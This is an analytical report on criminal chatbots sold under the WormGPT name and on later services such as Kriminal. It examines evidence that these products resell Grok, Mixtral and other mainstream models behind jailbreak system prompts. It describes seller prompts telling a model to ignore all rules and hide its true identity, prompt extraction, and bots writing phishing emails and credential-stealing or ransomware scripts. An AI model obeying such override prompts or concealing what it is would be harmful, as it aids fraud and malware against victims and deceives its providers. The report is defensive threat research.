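# The 2025 WormGPT variants built on Grok and Mixtral

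## WormGPT and its imitators in 2023 and 2024

WormGPT was a chatbot that a Portuguese programmer sold to criminals for a few weeks in the summer of 2023. He advertised it for work that ChatGPT refuses to do, such as writing malicious software. He closed it that August, but other sellers have since used the name for their own chatbots. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), by a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, traced two of these later products to models from the mainstream companies xAI and Mistral AI. By then, people had been reselling mainstream models in this way for about two years.

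### One request, from customer to model

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes replies, including code, to a user's prompts. Companies that offer LLMs to the public add guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. A criminal AI service is a chatbot or other AI tool marketed to people who want help with crime as a way around those refusals.

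A customer who wants an email that will persuade an accounts department to pay a fake invoice types the request into a chat window, often in the messaging app Telegram. The seller's software then puts a system prompt in front of the request. A system prompt is a set of instructions from whoever runs the chatbot, and the user normally never sees it. An honest business might use one to make a model answer as a travel agent, while a criminal seller uses it to give the model a new name and, usually, to carry a jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to answer requests its guardrails should make it refuse.

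The seller's software then sends the bundle through an API, a paid connection to a model on its provider's servers. The model processes the seller's instructions and the customer's request as one text and, if the jailbreak works, writes the email. The reply comes back through the API, and the customer sees it under the seller's brand.

A product like this, which puts its own interface and system prompt on top of someone else's model, is called a wrapper. Customers cannot see which model it uses, so the seller can call the model anything. The model's provider sees only an account sending requests, and that account may be stolen. An outsider can sometimes get the chatbot to reveal its hidden system prompt, a technique called prompt extraction.

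Jailbreaking a hosted model (one that users can reach only through servers its provider or another company controls) is the cheapest of three ways to build a service like WormGPT. The seller gets a strong model and needs no hardware, but the provider can close the account or block the jailbreak at any time.

A more independent seller can run an uncensored model, one that lacks guardrails or has had them removed. These models are usually also open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters (the numbers that determine their behaviour) and run them on their own machines. No provider can then switch the service off, but the seller has to pay for computers.

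The most ambitious option is to train a model. Training one from scratch is far too expensive for most criminals, so in practice they fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further to change its parameters and so its behaviour. The original WormGPT was made this way, if its author told the truth.

### The original WormGPT

In March 2023 a user called "Last" announced on Hack Forums, a large English-language site where people trade hacking tools, that he was developing WormGPT. He had sold data-stealing malware there before. He released WormGPT in June, on the 28th according to SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026). *Hype vs. Reality*, Sancho and Ciancaglini's report for the security company Trend Micro, lists the prices as €100 a month, €550 a year, or €5,000 for a private installation.

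Last said that WormGPT ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021, and insisted in his posts that it was not a jailbroken ChatGPT. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that he also claimed to have fine-tuned the model on confidential data with an emphasis on malware. These claims come from the seller himself, but Sancho and Ciancaglini judged WormGPT to be most likely the only real custom model mentioned on Hack Forums. They admitted that they did not know what data had gone into it.

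On 8 August 2023 the investigative reporter Brian Krebs identified Last as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old from Porto, on his site Krebs on Security (2023). Morais said that about 200 customers had paid, and that he had begun to block some subjects, including ransomware and financial crime, because he wanted people to see WormGPT as "uncensored" rather than criminal. In late July he had still been telling forum users that it would write malware most antivirus programs would miss. He also told Krebs that WormGPT was no different from any other uncensored AI, or from a jailbroken ChatGPT, except for its big dataset.

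WormGPT closed the same day. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* quotes the closing announcement, in which the seller blamed media attention and called the product "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". He added that anyone could do as well or better with a well-known jailbreak. This is an odd description of a model he had supposedly trained himself. It may have been false modesty, since a reporter had just named him, but if it was even roughly true, the next seller had no reason to train a model.

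WormGPT kept receiving payments after it closed. In *Malla*, a study from Indiana University Bloomington, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) identified one Bitcoin and one Ethereum address that WormGPT used for payments. They counted 84 incoming transactions, totalling $28,325, between 20 July and 12 September 2023, five weeks after the closure.

That total looks too high. The study lists the coins behind it as 0.241 bitcoin and 2.41 ether, and values the bitcoin at $26,783. That is about $111,000 per bitcoin, but bitcoin traded below $32,000 all that summer. At the prices of the time, the coins were worth roughly $11,000, which is also about what 84 customers would pay for one month each at €109, the price the study gives for WormGPT. Either the coin amounts or the dollar total must be wrong, so $28,325 is better read as an upper figure.

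It is also unclear who collected the money. The shop page that Lin and colleagues cite was titled "Wormgpt v4 is here!", and nothing in the study links it to Morais. He may have kept selling quietly, or someone else may have been using the WormGPT name.

### What was inside the imitators

To survey the whole market, Lin and colleagues collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023, and searched them for terms related to language models. They filtered the results with GPT-4 and checked them by hand, which left 25 advertisements for 14 services. The earliest dated from April 2023. The number of listings rose from two to 12 in July and August, while the press was writing about WormGPT.

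The researchers then tried to obtain all 14, asking each seller for a free copy first and paying if that failed. They obtained nine, two for free and seven by paying. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites advertised access by email as soon as a cryptocurrency payment cleared, but received nothing. The seller of DarkBERT grew suspicious of their questions and refused to sell. What follows covers only the sellers who delivered, so most of the best-known names are missing.

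For four services Lin and colleagues could establish the underlying model directly, and in each case it was OpenAI's.

| Service | Price | OpenAI model | How the researchers identified it | Replies with malicious code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | network traffic | 22% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | page of the platform hosting it | 5% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | source code | 57% |
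| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | source code | 52% |

Evil-GPT and WolfGPT used no jailbreak. Their sellers passed customers' requests to Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, older OpenAI models that Lin and colleagues class as uncensored. These models ran on OpenAI's servers and customers could reach them only through its API, so a seller could offer an uncensored model without running it on their own computer. Lin and colleagues list BadGPT, which did badly in every test, as running on a censored model, with no jailbreak recorded. That would mean its customers were paying $120 a month for GPT-3.5 with the guardrails on.

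Lin and colleagues had to infer the models behind three more services from clues and the style of their output. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT also appeared to use OpenAI's models, while FreedomGPT appeared to use Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, a free variant of an open-weight model from Meta. By this count, six of the seven services used OpenAI's models, and there was no sign that any of the sellers had trained their own.

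The free services were much the same. Lin and colleagues also found 198 chatbots that produced malicious content on Poe and FlowGPT, two legitimate platforms where anyone can add a system prompt to an existing model and publish the result. GPT-3.5 powered 174 of them, 22 used GPT-4 or one of Anthropic's Claude models, and two used an uncensored open-weight model.

Trend Micro's researchers came to a similar view by other means. In August 2023 they already suspected that most of WormGPT's rivals were wrappers. In spring 2024, TrendAI's *Back to the Hype* (TrendAI is the company's newer brand) reported that criminals seemed to have given up training models and turned to "jailbreak-as-a-service", which combines an anonymous connection to a legitimate model with a jailbreak that the seller keeps up to date. Some sellers, including EscapeGPT's, were open about this. BlackhatGPT's seller presented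 it as a new model and made demonstration videos, but the researchers connected to a web address shown in one video and found an interface that sent a jailbreak to OpenAI's API. They explain the shift away from training by saying that it is expensive, that jailbreaks still worked, and that profit-driven criminals take up a new tool only when it pays better than the old one.

Buyers were also skeptical. Sophos read four criminal forums after WormGPT closed and found one user asking whether XXXGPT was more than a jailbroken prompt, and another who had tried its demo and still got refusals. Two of the forums had fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrency over a similar period.

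### How good the output was

Lin and colleagues tested the nine samples with 31 requests taken mostly from the sellers' own advertisements, asking each one three times. Results varied widely and were not related to price, as the table shows. EscapeGPT, at about $65 a month, was the best at code. Two thirds of its answers compiled, and VirusTotal, which runs files past many antivirus engines, flagged none of those. But code that compiles and escapes detection may still do nothing useful. Two security professionals reviewed 30 such samples from across the study and found that four were harmless.

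In a harder test, the researchers asked the services for programs to exploit two known flaws in VICIdial, a piece of call-centre software, and set up a vulnerable copy to try them on. The services produced 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Only five contained an attack of the right type (SQL injection, which slips commands into a database query), and most of the others printed a description of the flaw or fetched the web page about it. The researchers then tried these 22 programs, and 17 more written for a third flaw, on WebGoat, a deliberately insecure program made for training. Seven of the 39 succeeded there, so the services could produce a textbook attack but could not adapt one to a real product.

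For phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords, 83 people recruited online judged a mix of genuine emails, phishing emails from the AI services, and phishing emails that predated GPT-3.5. They recognised 78% of the AI-written phishing emails, against 69% of the older ones. The gap was wider for fake websites, 73% to 58%.

I would not lean hard on the nine-point difference.

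The same people also marked 93 of 250 genuine emails as phishing, which suggests they were suspicious of emails in general, and the researchers had removed the sender addresses and links that people normally check. The AI-written emails were also easier to spot because 77% of them called for urgent action, such as resetting a password, compared with 30% of the older emails. A criminal who asked the AI for a different approach might well have closed the gap.

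Lin and colleagues also looked for signs of real use. None of the malicious code they had generated matched anything previously reported to VirusTotal, and none of the real phishing emails and pages they collected closely resembled their samples. The email comparison used only 71 real messages, so it is very weak evidence either way. All of these results come from 2023 models, and a wrapper improves when its seller switches it to a better model.

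### A name anyone could use

On 9 August 2023, the day after WormGPT closed, a seller was advertising Evil-GPT as the best alternative to it, for $10. Others used the WormGPT name. Kaspersky's *WormGPT-mimicking phishing scams surface on the Darknet* (2023), published seven weeks after the closure, describes a series of websites that appeared to sell fake access to WormGPT. The designs, prices and currencies differed from site to site, and some demanded payment before a "trial". Kaspersky acknowledged that nobody can be certain which underground sites are fraudulent, but Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT and received nothing, which is consistent with such a scam.

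By mid-2024 criminal shops were offering an "original" version 1, an "advanced" version 2 and an "ultimate" version 3, without explaining how they differed. In *Surging Hype*, Sancho and Ciancaglini could not tell whether these continued the old project or only kept its name for the notoriety. The version numbers don't settle the question, since the shop page titled "Wormgpt v4" was still online that June. SOCRadar found listings for a "WormGPT 3.0" in the unverified-sellers sections of major forums that year, and later found two public websites using the WormGPT name with no verifiable link to Morais.

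These sellers didn't need his model, his data or his permission. They needed only a Telegram bot, an account with a model provider and a working jailbreak, and those who meant to swindle their buyers didn't need even these. Simonovich calls WormGPT a brand name for uncensored models. In its coverage of his findings, the news site CyberScoop used the plural "WormGPTs" as a general term for AI tools sold underground.

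## What Cato reported in June 2025 and how strong the evidence is

Two of the sellers who took up the WormGPT name advertised on BreachForums, a popular underground forum. A user called "xzin0vich" posted a version there on 26 October 2024, and another called "keanu" posted a different one on 25 February 2025. Simonovich got access to both because he wanted to know whether criminals had begun to train their own uncensored models. In his findings, published on 17 June 2025, he concluded that neither seller had done so. He found that keanu was reselling Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and xzin0vich was reselling Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI. He labelled the products keanu-WormGPT and xzin0vich-WormGPT.

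He is probably right about both, but the evidence for Grok is much better than the evidence for Mixtral. Some press coverage also added details he had not reported.

### What the chatbots did

Customers reached both products through Telegram bots. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* quotes xzin0vich's advertisement, which offered help with "cyber security and hacking issues" and disclaimed legal responsibility for how customers used the bot. Buyers could subscribe or make a one-time payment. keanu's bot introduced itself as an "Uncensored Assistant" and otherwise described its purpose in harmless terms.

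Simonovich first asked each bot who it was. He then asked for a phishing email and for a script in PowerShell, a command language built into Windows, that would collect login credentials from a Windows 11 computer. Both bots complied, which shows that the guardrails were not working but is little evidence that the output was any good. He does not report running the scripts, and when Lin and colleagues tried the programs that the 2023 services had written to attack a real product, none worked.

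### The case for Grok

Simonovich next used jailbreak techniques on the bots to find out which models they ran on. keanu-WormGPT's output named Grok. A few days later, he extracted its system prompt. According to CyberScoop, he did this by recovering the first 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) the model had processed, which is where a system prompt appears.

Malwarebytes' *Jailbroken AIs are helping cybercriminals to hone their craft* (2025) transcribes part of the extracted prompt. In it, the seller greets the model as Grok, tells it to play a character named WormGPT who ignores all rules, including xAI's policies, and instructs it to hide its true identity. A few days later, Simonovich extracted a different prompt. The seller had apparently added instructions not to reveal it.

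The model's answer that it is Grok could be misleading, because the seller might have instructed a different model to call itself Grok, or the model might have hallucinated the answer.

The bot's own statement that it was Grok does little to rule out either. A model repeats a name from its training or its prompt, and a system prompt can override the name it learned in training. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that only a small subset of the models tested could correctly state their own name or origin. Many confidently gave a wrong one, including a fine-tuned version of Mixtral that called itself ChatGPT.

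Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, put up to 77 identity questions to each of 27 models and found that seven misidentified themselves. To check whether these seven were secretly copies of other models, they compared the word patterns in the models' answers. The patterns differed, so they attributed the errors to hallucination, the tendency of models to produce plausible falsehoods. They deliberately excluded dishonest resellers, so the seven-in-27 figure doesn't show how often a criminal service gives the wrong name. One of their cases is relevant to the decoy theory. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, had once appeared to credit OpenAI with its development, but by the time of the tests it named iFlytek every time, so a vendor can evidently change what its model says about its origin.

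Still, the mistaken answers tend to point to OpenAI. Pasquini and colleagues attribute the mistakes mostly to training on text generated by OpenAI's models. Of the 14 misidentified models they list, eight had OpenAI or one of its products among their answers, and none had Grok. There was less Grok output to train on in 2024 than in 2025, but a false identity is still more likely to be ChatGPT than Grok.

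The leaked prompt is much better evidence. Lin and colleagues tried a simple extraction request on 143 chatbots whose prompts they already knew, and it succeeded 93% of the time. The recovered text was close to the original, scoring 0.88 for wording and 0.83 for meaning on scales where 1 is a perfect match. So instructions extracted from a chatbot are usually close to the real ones. The 93% figure comes from free chatbots on two public platforms in 2023, and it may be too high for a bot whose seller is trying to prevent leaks.

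A genuine prompt could name the wrong model, but that would mean keanu wrote a jailbreak for Grok and sent it to something else. Jailbreaks often address their target by name, and "chatgpt" and "openai" were among the top terms in the jailbreaks Lin and colleagues collected. The prompt keanu used looks like the same sort of text adapted to xAI. It would also be a strange decoy, because keanu had ordered the model to conceal what it was. A seller who wanted customers to think they were getting Grok could have said so in the advertisement.

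The second prompt is harder to interpret. Simonovich took the change to mean that keanu had rewritten the instructions, and the new lines about secrecy support this. But the text would probably also differ if the model had made up a prompt both times. Simonovich does not report repeating the request several times in one day, which would have helped because only a real prompt is likely to come back nearly the same each time.

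Simonovich writes that the bot "appears to be a wrapper", then concludes that it uses the Grok API. He did not observe the connection, and the prompt identifies the model but not how keanu reached it. The inference is reasonable, since some kind of API is the obvious way to run a Telegram bot on Grok. But keanu could have held an xAI account, stolen someone else's, or used an intermediary that resells access to several companies' models.

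### The case for Mixtral

For xzin0vich-WormGPT, Simonovich again extracted a system prompt, which included the instruction that WormGPT "should not answer the standard Mixtral model" and should always reply in "WormGPT mode". He considered whether this line might be a leftover or a false trail, but rejected both possibilities because the bot's output under what he calls simulated "duress" also included two technical settings that match Mixtral's. He therefore concluded "with high confidence" that the product ran on Mixtral.

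The first setting was two active experts per token. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024), Mistral's paper on Mixtral 8x7B, explains that each layer of the model contains eight separate blocks of parameters, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores the eight experts, picks the top two, and adds their outputs together, weighted by their scores. The model has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for any one token, which reduces the computation needed to run it.

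The second setting was eight key-value heads, which are part of attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier parts of a text. An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys stored for earlier tokens, and the matches determine how much of each stored value it uses. Mixtral has 32 query heads but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. This arrangement, called grouped-query attention, saves memory.

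Both numbers match the paper, but a model cannot normally look up its own configuration. The software that runs the model reads the settings file, while the model receives only text. It can state its settings if they are in the prompt or were in its training data. Otherwise, its answer is a guess.

Jiang and colleagues published these two details in a January 2024 paper, nine months before xzin0vich's advertisement, so any model trained later may have had them in its training data. If told that it was Mixtral, such a model could have repeated them on request. The original Mixtral is less likely to have been trained on them, because people were already using it in December 2023, before the paper came out.

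The labels are also odd. Simonovich quotes the settings as "top_k_routers" and "kv_heads", whereas the paper has "top_k_experts" and "n_kv_heads". A public settings file for a Mixtral-based model on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, has "num_experts_per_token" and "num_key_value_heads". "Top_k_routers" is not a sensible name, because Mixtral selects the top two experts, not routers. A model copying from a real file would not produce such a label, but one piecing together a plausible answer might well do so.

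The values are also not distinctive. Mixtral has the same architecture as Mistral's earlier model, Mistral 7B, apart from the experts, and the Mixtral paper compares the model's use of two experts per token with that of GShard, an older design. A model trained on text about the field could have guessed both numbers.

The remaining evidence, the line in the prompt, is decent, because xzin0vich had little reason to mention Mixtral without using it at some point. But xzin0vich might have since switched to a newer model without editing the prompt. Sellers recycle prompts (Lin and colleagues found that EscapeGPT's resembled a publicly known jailbreak), and by June 2025 Mixtral 8x7B was a year and a half old. Mixtral is still the best guess, particularly as its licence lets anyone run it free of charge, but one line of a prompt is not enough to support "high confidence".

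Simonovich's suggestion that someone had fine-tuned the model is even weaker. He calls fine-tuning on "specialized illicit datasets" likely in one place but only potential in another, and he reports no behavior that would require it. A jailbreak in the system prompt would explain everything he saw the bot do. If anything, the instruction not to answer like the standard Mixtral suggests that the model would otherwise have done so. Even if the model was fine-tuned, xzin0vich may not have done it, since other people had already published fine-tuned versions of Mixtral.

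### Checks that Cato could have added

Lin and colleagues had used a stricter standard a year earlier. They considered a model identified only if source code, network traffic or the hosting platform's page identified it. EscapeGPT's traffic contained a label naming GPT-3.5, but they called this inconclusive because the seller ran the server, and they went on to test the output. By that standard, both of Simonovich's identifications are inferences. He could not have inspected the traffic in the same way, because a customer's device exchanges messages only with Telegram, and the customer cannot see the traffic between the seller's software and the model.

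He could have compared the bots' writing with that of known models. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier to do this on 15,114 responses from six candidate models. Its precision and recall were both 0.87, so about 87% of its attributions were right and it identified about 87% of each model's responses. Neither Grok nor Mixtral was among the six, so Cato would have had to train a new version.

LLMmap, a tool built by Pasquini and colleagues, needs only eight questions to identify a model. They chose these from about 50 candidates, looking for questions that different models answer differently but that each model answers similarly whatever its system prompt. Useful types included requests that models normally refuse, sentences that mix languages, and "Who created you?" The tool picked the right model from 42 versions more than 95% of the time. The only closed models among the 42 came from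 OpenAI and Anthropic, so here too Cato would have had to add Grok.

Such tools do worse on realistic services. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) hid 12 models behind 18 system prompts, many of them long and written for actual products. When LLMmap's reference answers came from a single general prompt, its first choice was correct 36.6% of the time. Their own method, choosing among 27 candidates, was correct 80.6% of the time. One part of it gives each candidate the first half of the service's answer and measures which continuation is closest to the real second half. This method appeared more than a year after Cato's report.

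But Cato had the hidden prompts, which these researchers did not. Simonovich could have given keanu's leaked prompt to Grok and several rival models, asked them all the same harmless questions, and published how closely each model's answers matched the bot's. He could have done the same with xzin0vich's prompt and Mixtral. If the name was a decoy or an invention, the named model should have matched no better than the others. This comparison would have been far more informative than the two settings.

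xAI could probably have settled the question of Grok by searching its own records for the leaked text. Neither xAI nor Mistral had answered CyberScoop by the time it published, and The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that both left repeated requests for comment unanswered.

### What the press coverage blurred

The most common error is attributing the 2023 WormGPT's prices to the new variants. Simonovich's account of the 2023 tool lists prices of €60 to €100 a month, €550 a year, and €5,000 for a private installation. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025) attributes these prices correctly. However, Rapid7's *AI goes on offense* lists subscriptions to the new variants from around €60, and SC Media's *Cybercriminals sell modified AI on BreachForums* gives their price as up to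 $5,000.

The mistake is easy to make because Simonovich wrote the passage in the present tense. His report gives no price for either new product, but according to CyberScoop, he said "these tools" cost about €550 a year, so he may have told its reporter something he left out of the report.

He also put the membership of xzin0vich's Telegram channel at about 7,500. Information Security Buzz described the chatbot as having "about 7,500 subscribers", which sounds like paying customers. But people can join a channel without buying the product it advertises, and the members may have included onlookers and security researchers. The original WormGPT, which got far more publicity, had about 200 paying customers, according to its author.

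Other outlets hardened his inferences into facts. Information Security Buzz wrote that keanu's chatbot had itself disclosed the use of Grok's API, when by Simonovich's account it had only named Grok. Enterprise Security Tech described both variants as "actively circulating on BreachForums", but the forum had been offline since April, as Malwarebytes pointed out. (The bots ran on Telegram, so the closure need not have stopped them.)

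An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025), collects 13 articles from the ten days after publication and classifies the case as an incident in which AI had already caused harm. An AI wrote the explanation for that label, and the page carries a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Simonovich did not describe any victim or any attack carried out with either bot.

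The Decoder's *Cybercriminals are upgrading WormGPT with new AI models* reports that Cato saw a "significant shift" in the misuse of language models. Simonovich used that phrase only for the change from the original WormGPT, which was based on GPT-J, to the new variants. Resold models were already common in the wider market, and his report added two more companies to the list of those whose models were being resold.

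The outside experts reporters consulted assumed the identifications were correct and talked mostly about how common such products had become. Dave Tyson of Apollo Information Systems told The Record that the dark web had hundreds of uncensored models, several of them built on other popular models such as DeepSeek.

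## Criminal AI services examined since the report, up to December 2026

Two chatbots are very few to judge a market by, especially if Tyson's estimate of hundreds is close. Investigators have examined several more since June 2025. Where they could identify the main model, it came from a mainstream company, as Simonovich had concluded about the two he examined. The evidence for two of the newer services, Kriminal and one whose source code leaked, is clearly better than Cato's. The models behind two others, WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT, are still unknown.

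### WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT

Advertisements for yet another WormGPT began to appear on Telegram and on forums such as DarknetArmy around 27 September 2025. The sellers charged $50 a month, $110 for three months, $175 a year or $220 for permanent access, and they also offered the full source code. Unit 42 called the product WormGPT 4, after its Telegram channel, to distinguish it from other sites using the name. (A shop page had used the title "Wormgpt v4" more than a year earlier, but nothing shows that the same people ran both.)

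Unit 42 asked the chatbot for a script to encrypt every PDF file on a Windows computer. The chatbot produced one in PowerShell, with an option to send stolen files over the anonymity network Tor. It also wrote a ransom note giving the victim 72 hours to pay before the price doubled. Unit 42 calls the script functional in its main text and rudimentary in a caption, and does not describe running it.

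WormGPT 4's developers will not say whether they trained a model or are jailbreaking someone else's. Unit 42 still presents it as a "purpose-built" malicious model, but a jailbroken mainstream model could have written the same script and note. WormGPT 4 may be a wrapper around an existing model, since a seller who had paid for serious training would be unlikely to offer permanent access for $220, but this is weak evidence.

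KawaiiGPT, which became known in July 2025, is free. Users download a program from the code-sharing site GitHub and type requests at a command line. In Unit 42's tests, it wrote a phishing email from an invented bank and a Python script for moving from one Linux machine to another. Unit 42 acknowledged that the script contained nothing very new.

KawaiiGPT's creator claims that it is a custom-built model, not a jailbroken version of a public one. Unit 42 leaves the question open, but two details in its report make the claim doubtful. Its researchers often had the program running in under five minutes, which leaves little time to download a capable model's parameters. A weekly update from the creator also discusses operating expenses and mentions "Grok / Claude". Both details suggest that the program sends requests to models running elsewhere, though they do not establish which ones. The creator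 reported more than 500 registered users, and the Telegram channel had 180 members in early November 2025.

### Kriminal

Kriminal is a subscription chatbot that operates on the open web and can be found through Google. It has a public price list and accepts cryptocurrency. Its sellers advertised it on a cybercrime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, an August 2026 study by the security company ThreatDown, showed that Kriminal was almost exactly that kind of jailbreak.

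Kriminal has five tiers. The free tier allows a limited number of messages, and the paid tiers run from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800. Subscribers pay between five and seven cents a message, compared with ten cents for a single message to the main model. Some jobs are priced separately, such as compiling a dossier on a person from public sources (55 to 90 cents) or tracing a cryptocurrency payment (12 cents). Customers can also connect Kriminal to ordinary programming tools.

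The $99 tier adds four "agents", or personas for particular kinds of work. ThreatDown says the operators' labels for these agents reveal criminal intent. This is fair for the agent that writes "offensive code", but less so for the one ThreatDown associates with money laundering, because its label mentions financial intelligence and asset tracing, which investigators also do.

The evidence about the models comes mainly from the site's interface code, which anyone can read because browsers download it to display the pages. In it, ThreatDown found a list of suppliers with links to the pages where Kriminal's operators top up their credit. The entry for xAI describes Grok as the "primary inference engine for all chat and agent runs". Kriminal's agents also use Mistral Large and Meta's Llama 3.3 through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to models from many providers. Both are open-weight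 models, but the operators evidently preferred renting them to running their own machines. The third supplier, Tavily, provides web search.

The list is stronger evidence than a leaked system prompt. The operators seem to have written it for their own use, and it contradicts their advertising, so it is unlikely to be a decoy. However, ThreatDown had only the code that runs in the customer's browser, and the requests to xAI are sent from Kriminal's server. The list shows which suppliers the operators had set up when they wrote it, but they could have changed models on the server since.

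The list names three Grok 3 models and unspecified "vision models", but when ThreatDown asked the chatbot to drop its persona and identify itself, it said it was Grok 4. The operators may have upgraded without updating the list, xAI may have been answering requests for the old model with a newer one, or the chatbot may have got its version wrong. ThreatDown does not discuss the mismatch and treats the answer as consistent with the list because both point to xAI.

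The chatbot's answer and the code both indicate an xAI model, but the answer indicates Grok 4 and the code Grok 3. The version matters for judging how capable the product is, and the chatbot's answer cannot settle it. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) treats the Grok finding as confirmed by two independent methods, which overstates the value of the chatbot's answer. ThreatDown itself calls such answers "suggestive, not evidence".

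The chatbot gave a more useful answer when ThreatDown asked which company supplied its live search. It named Tavily, which is also the company named in the code. A model could not have learned from its training which search company Kriminal had hired. The name was probably in the text that Kriminal's software sent it, so the answer is a reasonable sign that the supplier list described the service as it was running.

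The chatbot also gave ThreatDown its system prompt, which contains a jailbreak. Kriminal therefore works the same way as keanu's bot, but has a better storefront and more suppliers.

The evidence that Kriminal uses Anthropic's Claude is weaker. Its code offers a model called CIPHER for long documents at 15 cents a message and links it to Claude. But the supplier list that ThreatDown published has no entry for Anthropic, and the OpenRouter entry mentions only the Mistral and Meta models. ThreatDown notes that the code does not show how Kriminal gets access to Claude, yet states as fact in its conclusion that Claude handles this work. SecureWorld is more careful and points out that the code is the only evidence for Claude, which is not true of Grok. The operators may have a route to Claude that the list omits. They also charge 50% more for CIPHER than for the main model, so they would profit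 from sending those requests to a cheaper model without telling customers.

Kriminal's sellers claimed on its home page that it had more than 2,300 active users, who had sent more than 18,400 messages. Nobody has verified these figures. Even if they are accurate, users sent an average of about eight messages each, and all the messages together would have brought in about $1,840 at the full price of ten cents each.

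### The service whose source code leaked

Leaked source code gave an even better view of one of these services. Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, examined the code for *AI and Cybersecurity 2027*, a survey it produced with the AI Talent Hub at ITMO University in St Petersburg. The findings appeared at the start of December 2026. According to *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant, the service used an open model from Mistral, with a system prompt instructing it to play an AI without restrictions.

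The sellers had advertised automatic port scanning, which checks a computer for network services an attacker might use to get in. They had also promised that the service could generate polymorphic viruses, which change their own code to avoid detection. Neither feature existed, and the service could only retell publicly available articles about cybersecurity.

More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid, according to Positive Investing's *ИИ в кибербезе*, a post on the company's blog for shareholders. Morais claimed about the same number of paying customers for the original WormGPT in 2023. Figures from leaked records deserve more trust than those on Kriminal's home page, because the sellers did not choose to publish them.

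These accounts do not name the service, but it was probably another WormGPT. Earlier in 2026, Positive Technologies' *ИИ в 2026* ("AI in 2026") described a February leak from a service of that name. The details match closely: a Mistral model, a collection of material about cyberattacks, more than 4,000 accounts, 200 subscribers, and advertised scanning tools that did not exist.

The earlier account also identifies the model as Mistral 7B. Mistral released that model in September 2023, the month after Morais closed his chatbot, so the product described was a later one using the WormGPT name. Nothing connects that product to xzin0vich, whose bot also seems to have run on a Mistral model.

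Positive Technologies also explains where the apparent expertise came from. The sellers had used retrieval-augmented generation to combine the model with summaries of news about cyberattacks. When a customer asks a question, the software searches the summaries for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model bases its answer on them. This costs very little and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A customer could easily mistake the result for a model trained on hacking material, but the news articles were free to read online.

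Mistral 7B is a surprising choice. It has about 7 billion parameters, hardly more than the 6 billion of GPT-J, on which the first WormGPT supposedly ran. The December survey estimates that open-weight models match closed ones on cybersecurity tasks after five to 13 months. By that estimate, the sellers could have downloaded a far better model for free. They may have wanted to spend less on hardware, or perhaps found that customers would pay anyway.

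Also in February 2026, according to SOCRadar, a BreachForums user posted what they claimed was the full database of one of the public WormGPT websites, exposing more than 19,000 users. That is nearly five times the number Positive Technologies gives. Two services using the WormGPT name may have leaked data in the same month, or the person who posted the database may have exaggerated.

### How the services compare

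The table lists these services alongside the two that Cato examined. "Unknown" means that no investigator has identified the model, so the product may not be a wrapper.

| Service | Date | Investigator | Reported model | Type of evidence | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keanu-WormGPT | June 2025 | Cato Networks | Grok | extracted system prompt, chatbot's own answer | not reported |
| xzin0vich-WormGPT | June 2025 | Cato Networks | Mixtral | extracted system prompt, settings given by the chatbot | not reported |
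| KawaiiGPT | first seen July 2025 | Unit 42 | unknown, though probably a wrapper | creator's unverified claim of a custom model | free |
| WormGPT 4 | on sale from September 2025 | Unit 42 | unknown | none, as the sellers will not say | $50 a month to $220 for permanent access |
| Kriminal | August 2026 | ThreatDown | mainly Grok, with Mistral Large and Llama 3.3; Claude less certain | interface code, extracted system prompt, chatbot's own answers | free to $99 a month |
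| Unnamed, probably a WormGPT | December 2026 | Positive Technologies and ITMO University | an open Mistral model, probably Mistral 7B | leaked source code | not reported; similar services cost $60 to $700 |

The four services whose models have been identified all used one from a mainstream company. This fits what Lin and colleagues found in 2023, although OpenAI's models dominated then and none of these four has a reported link to OpenAI. On this evidence, Cato's two variants look fairly ordinary.

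### What the sample leaves out

These six services are not a random sample. Security companies choose what to investigate, and because they have products to sell, a famous name or a link to a well-known AI company makes a case more attractive to write up. Four of the six probably used the WormGPT name, a proportion that cannot be true of the market as a whole.

Identifying the model also depends on the seller making mistakes. Kriminal's operators left their supplier list visible to any visitor, and keanu's bot disclosed its instructions. A more careful reseller would appear in the table as "unknown", and so would someone who had trained their own model. The leaked service is less open to this objection, because a source code leak could equally have exposed a custom model. But it is only one service, and sellers whose source code leaks may also be less competent than average in other ways.

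The table also leaves out sellers who deliver nothing. Positive Technologies writes that tools that really use AI are much rarer on underground sites than frauds that only use the term to attract attention. If so, the typical advertised tool is neither a wrapper nor a custom model.

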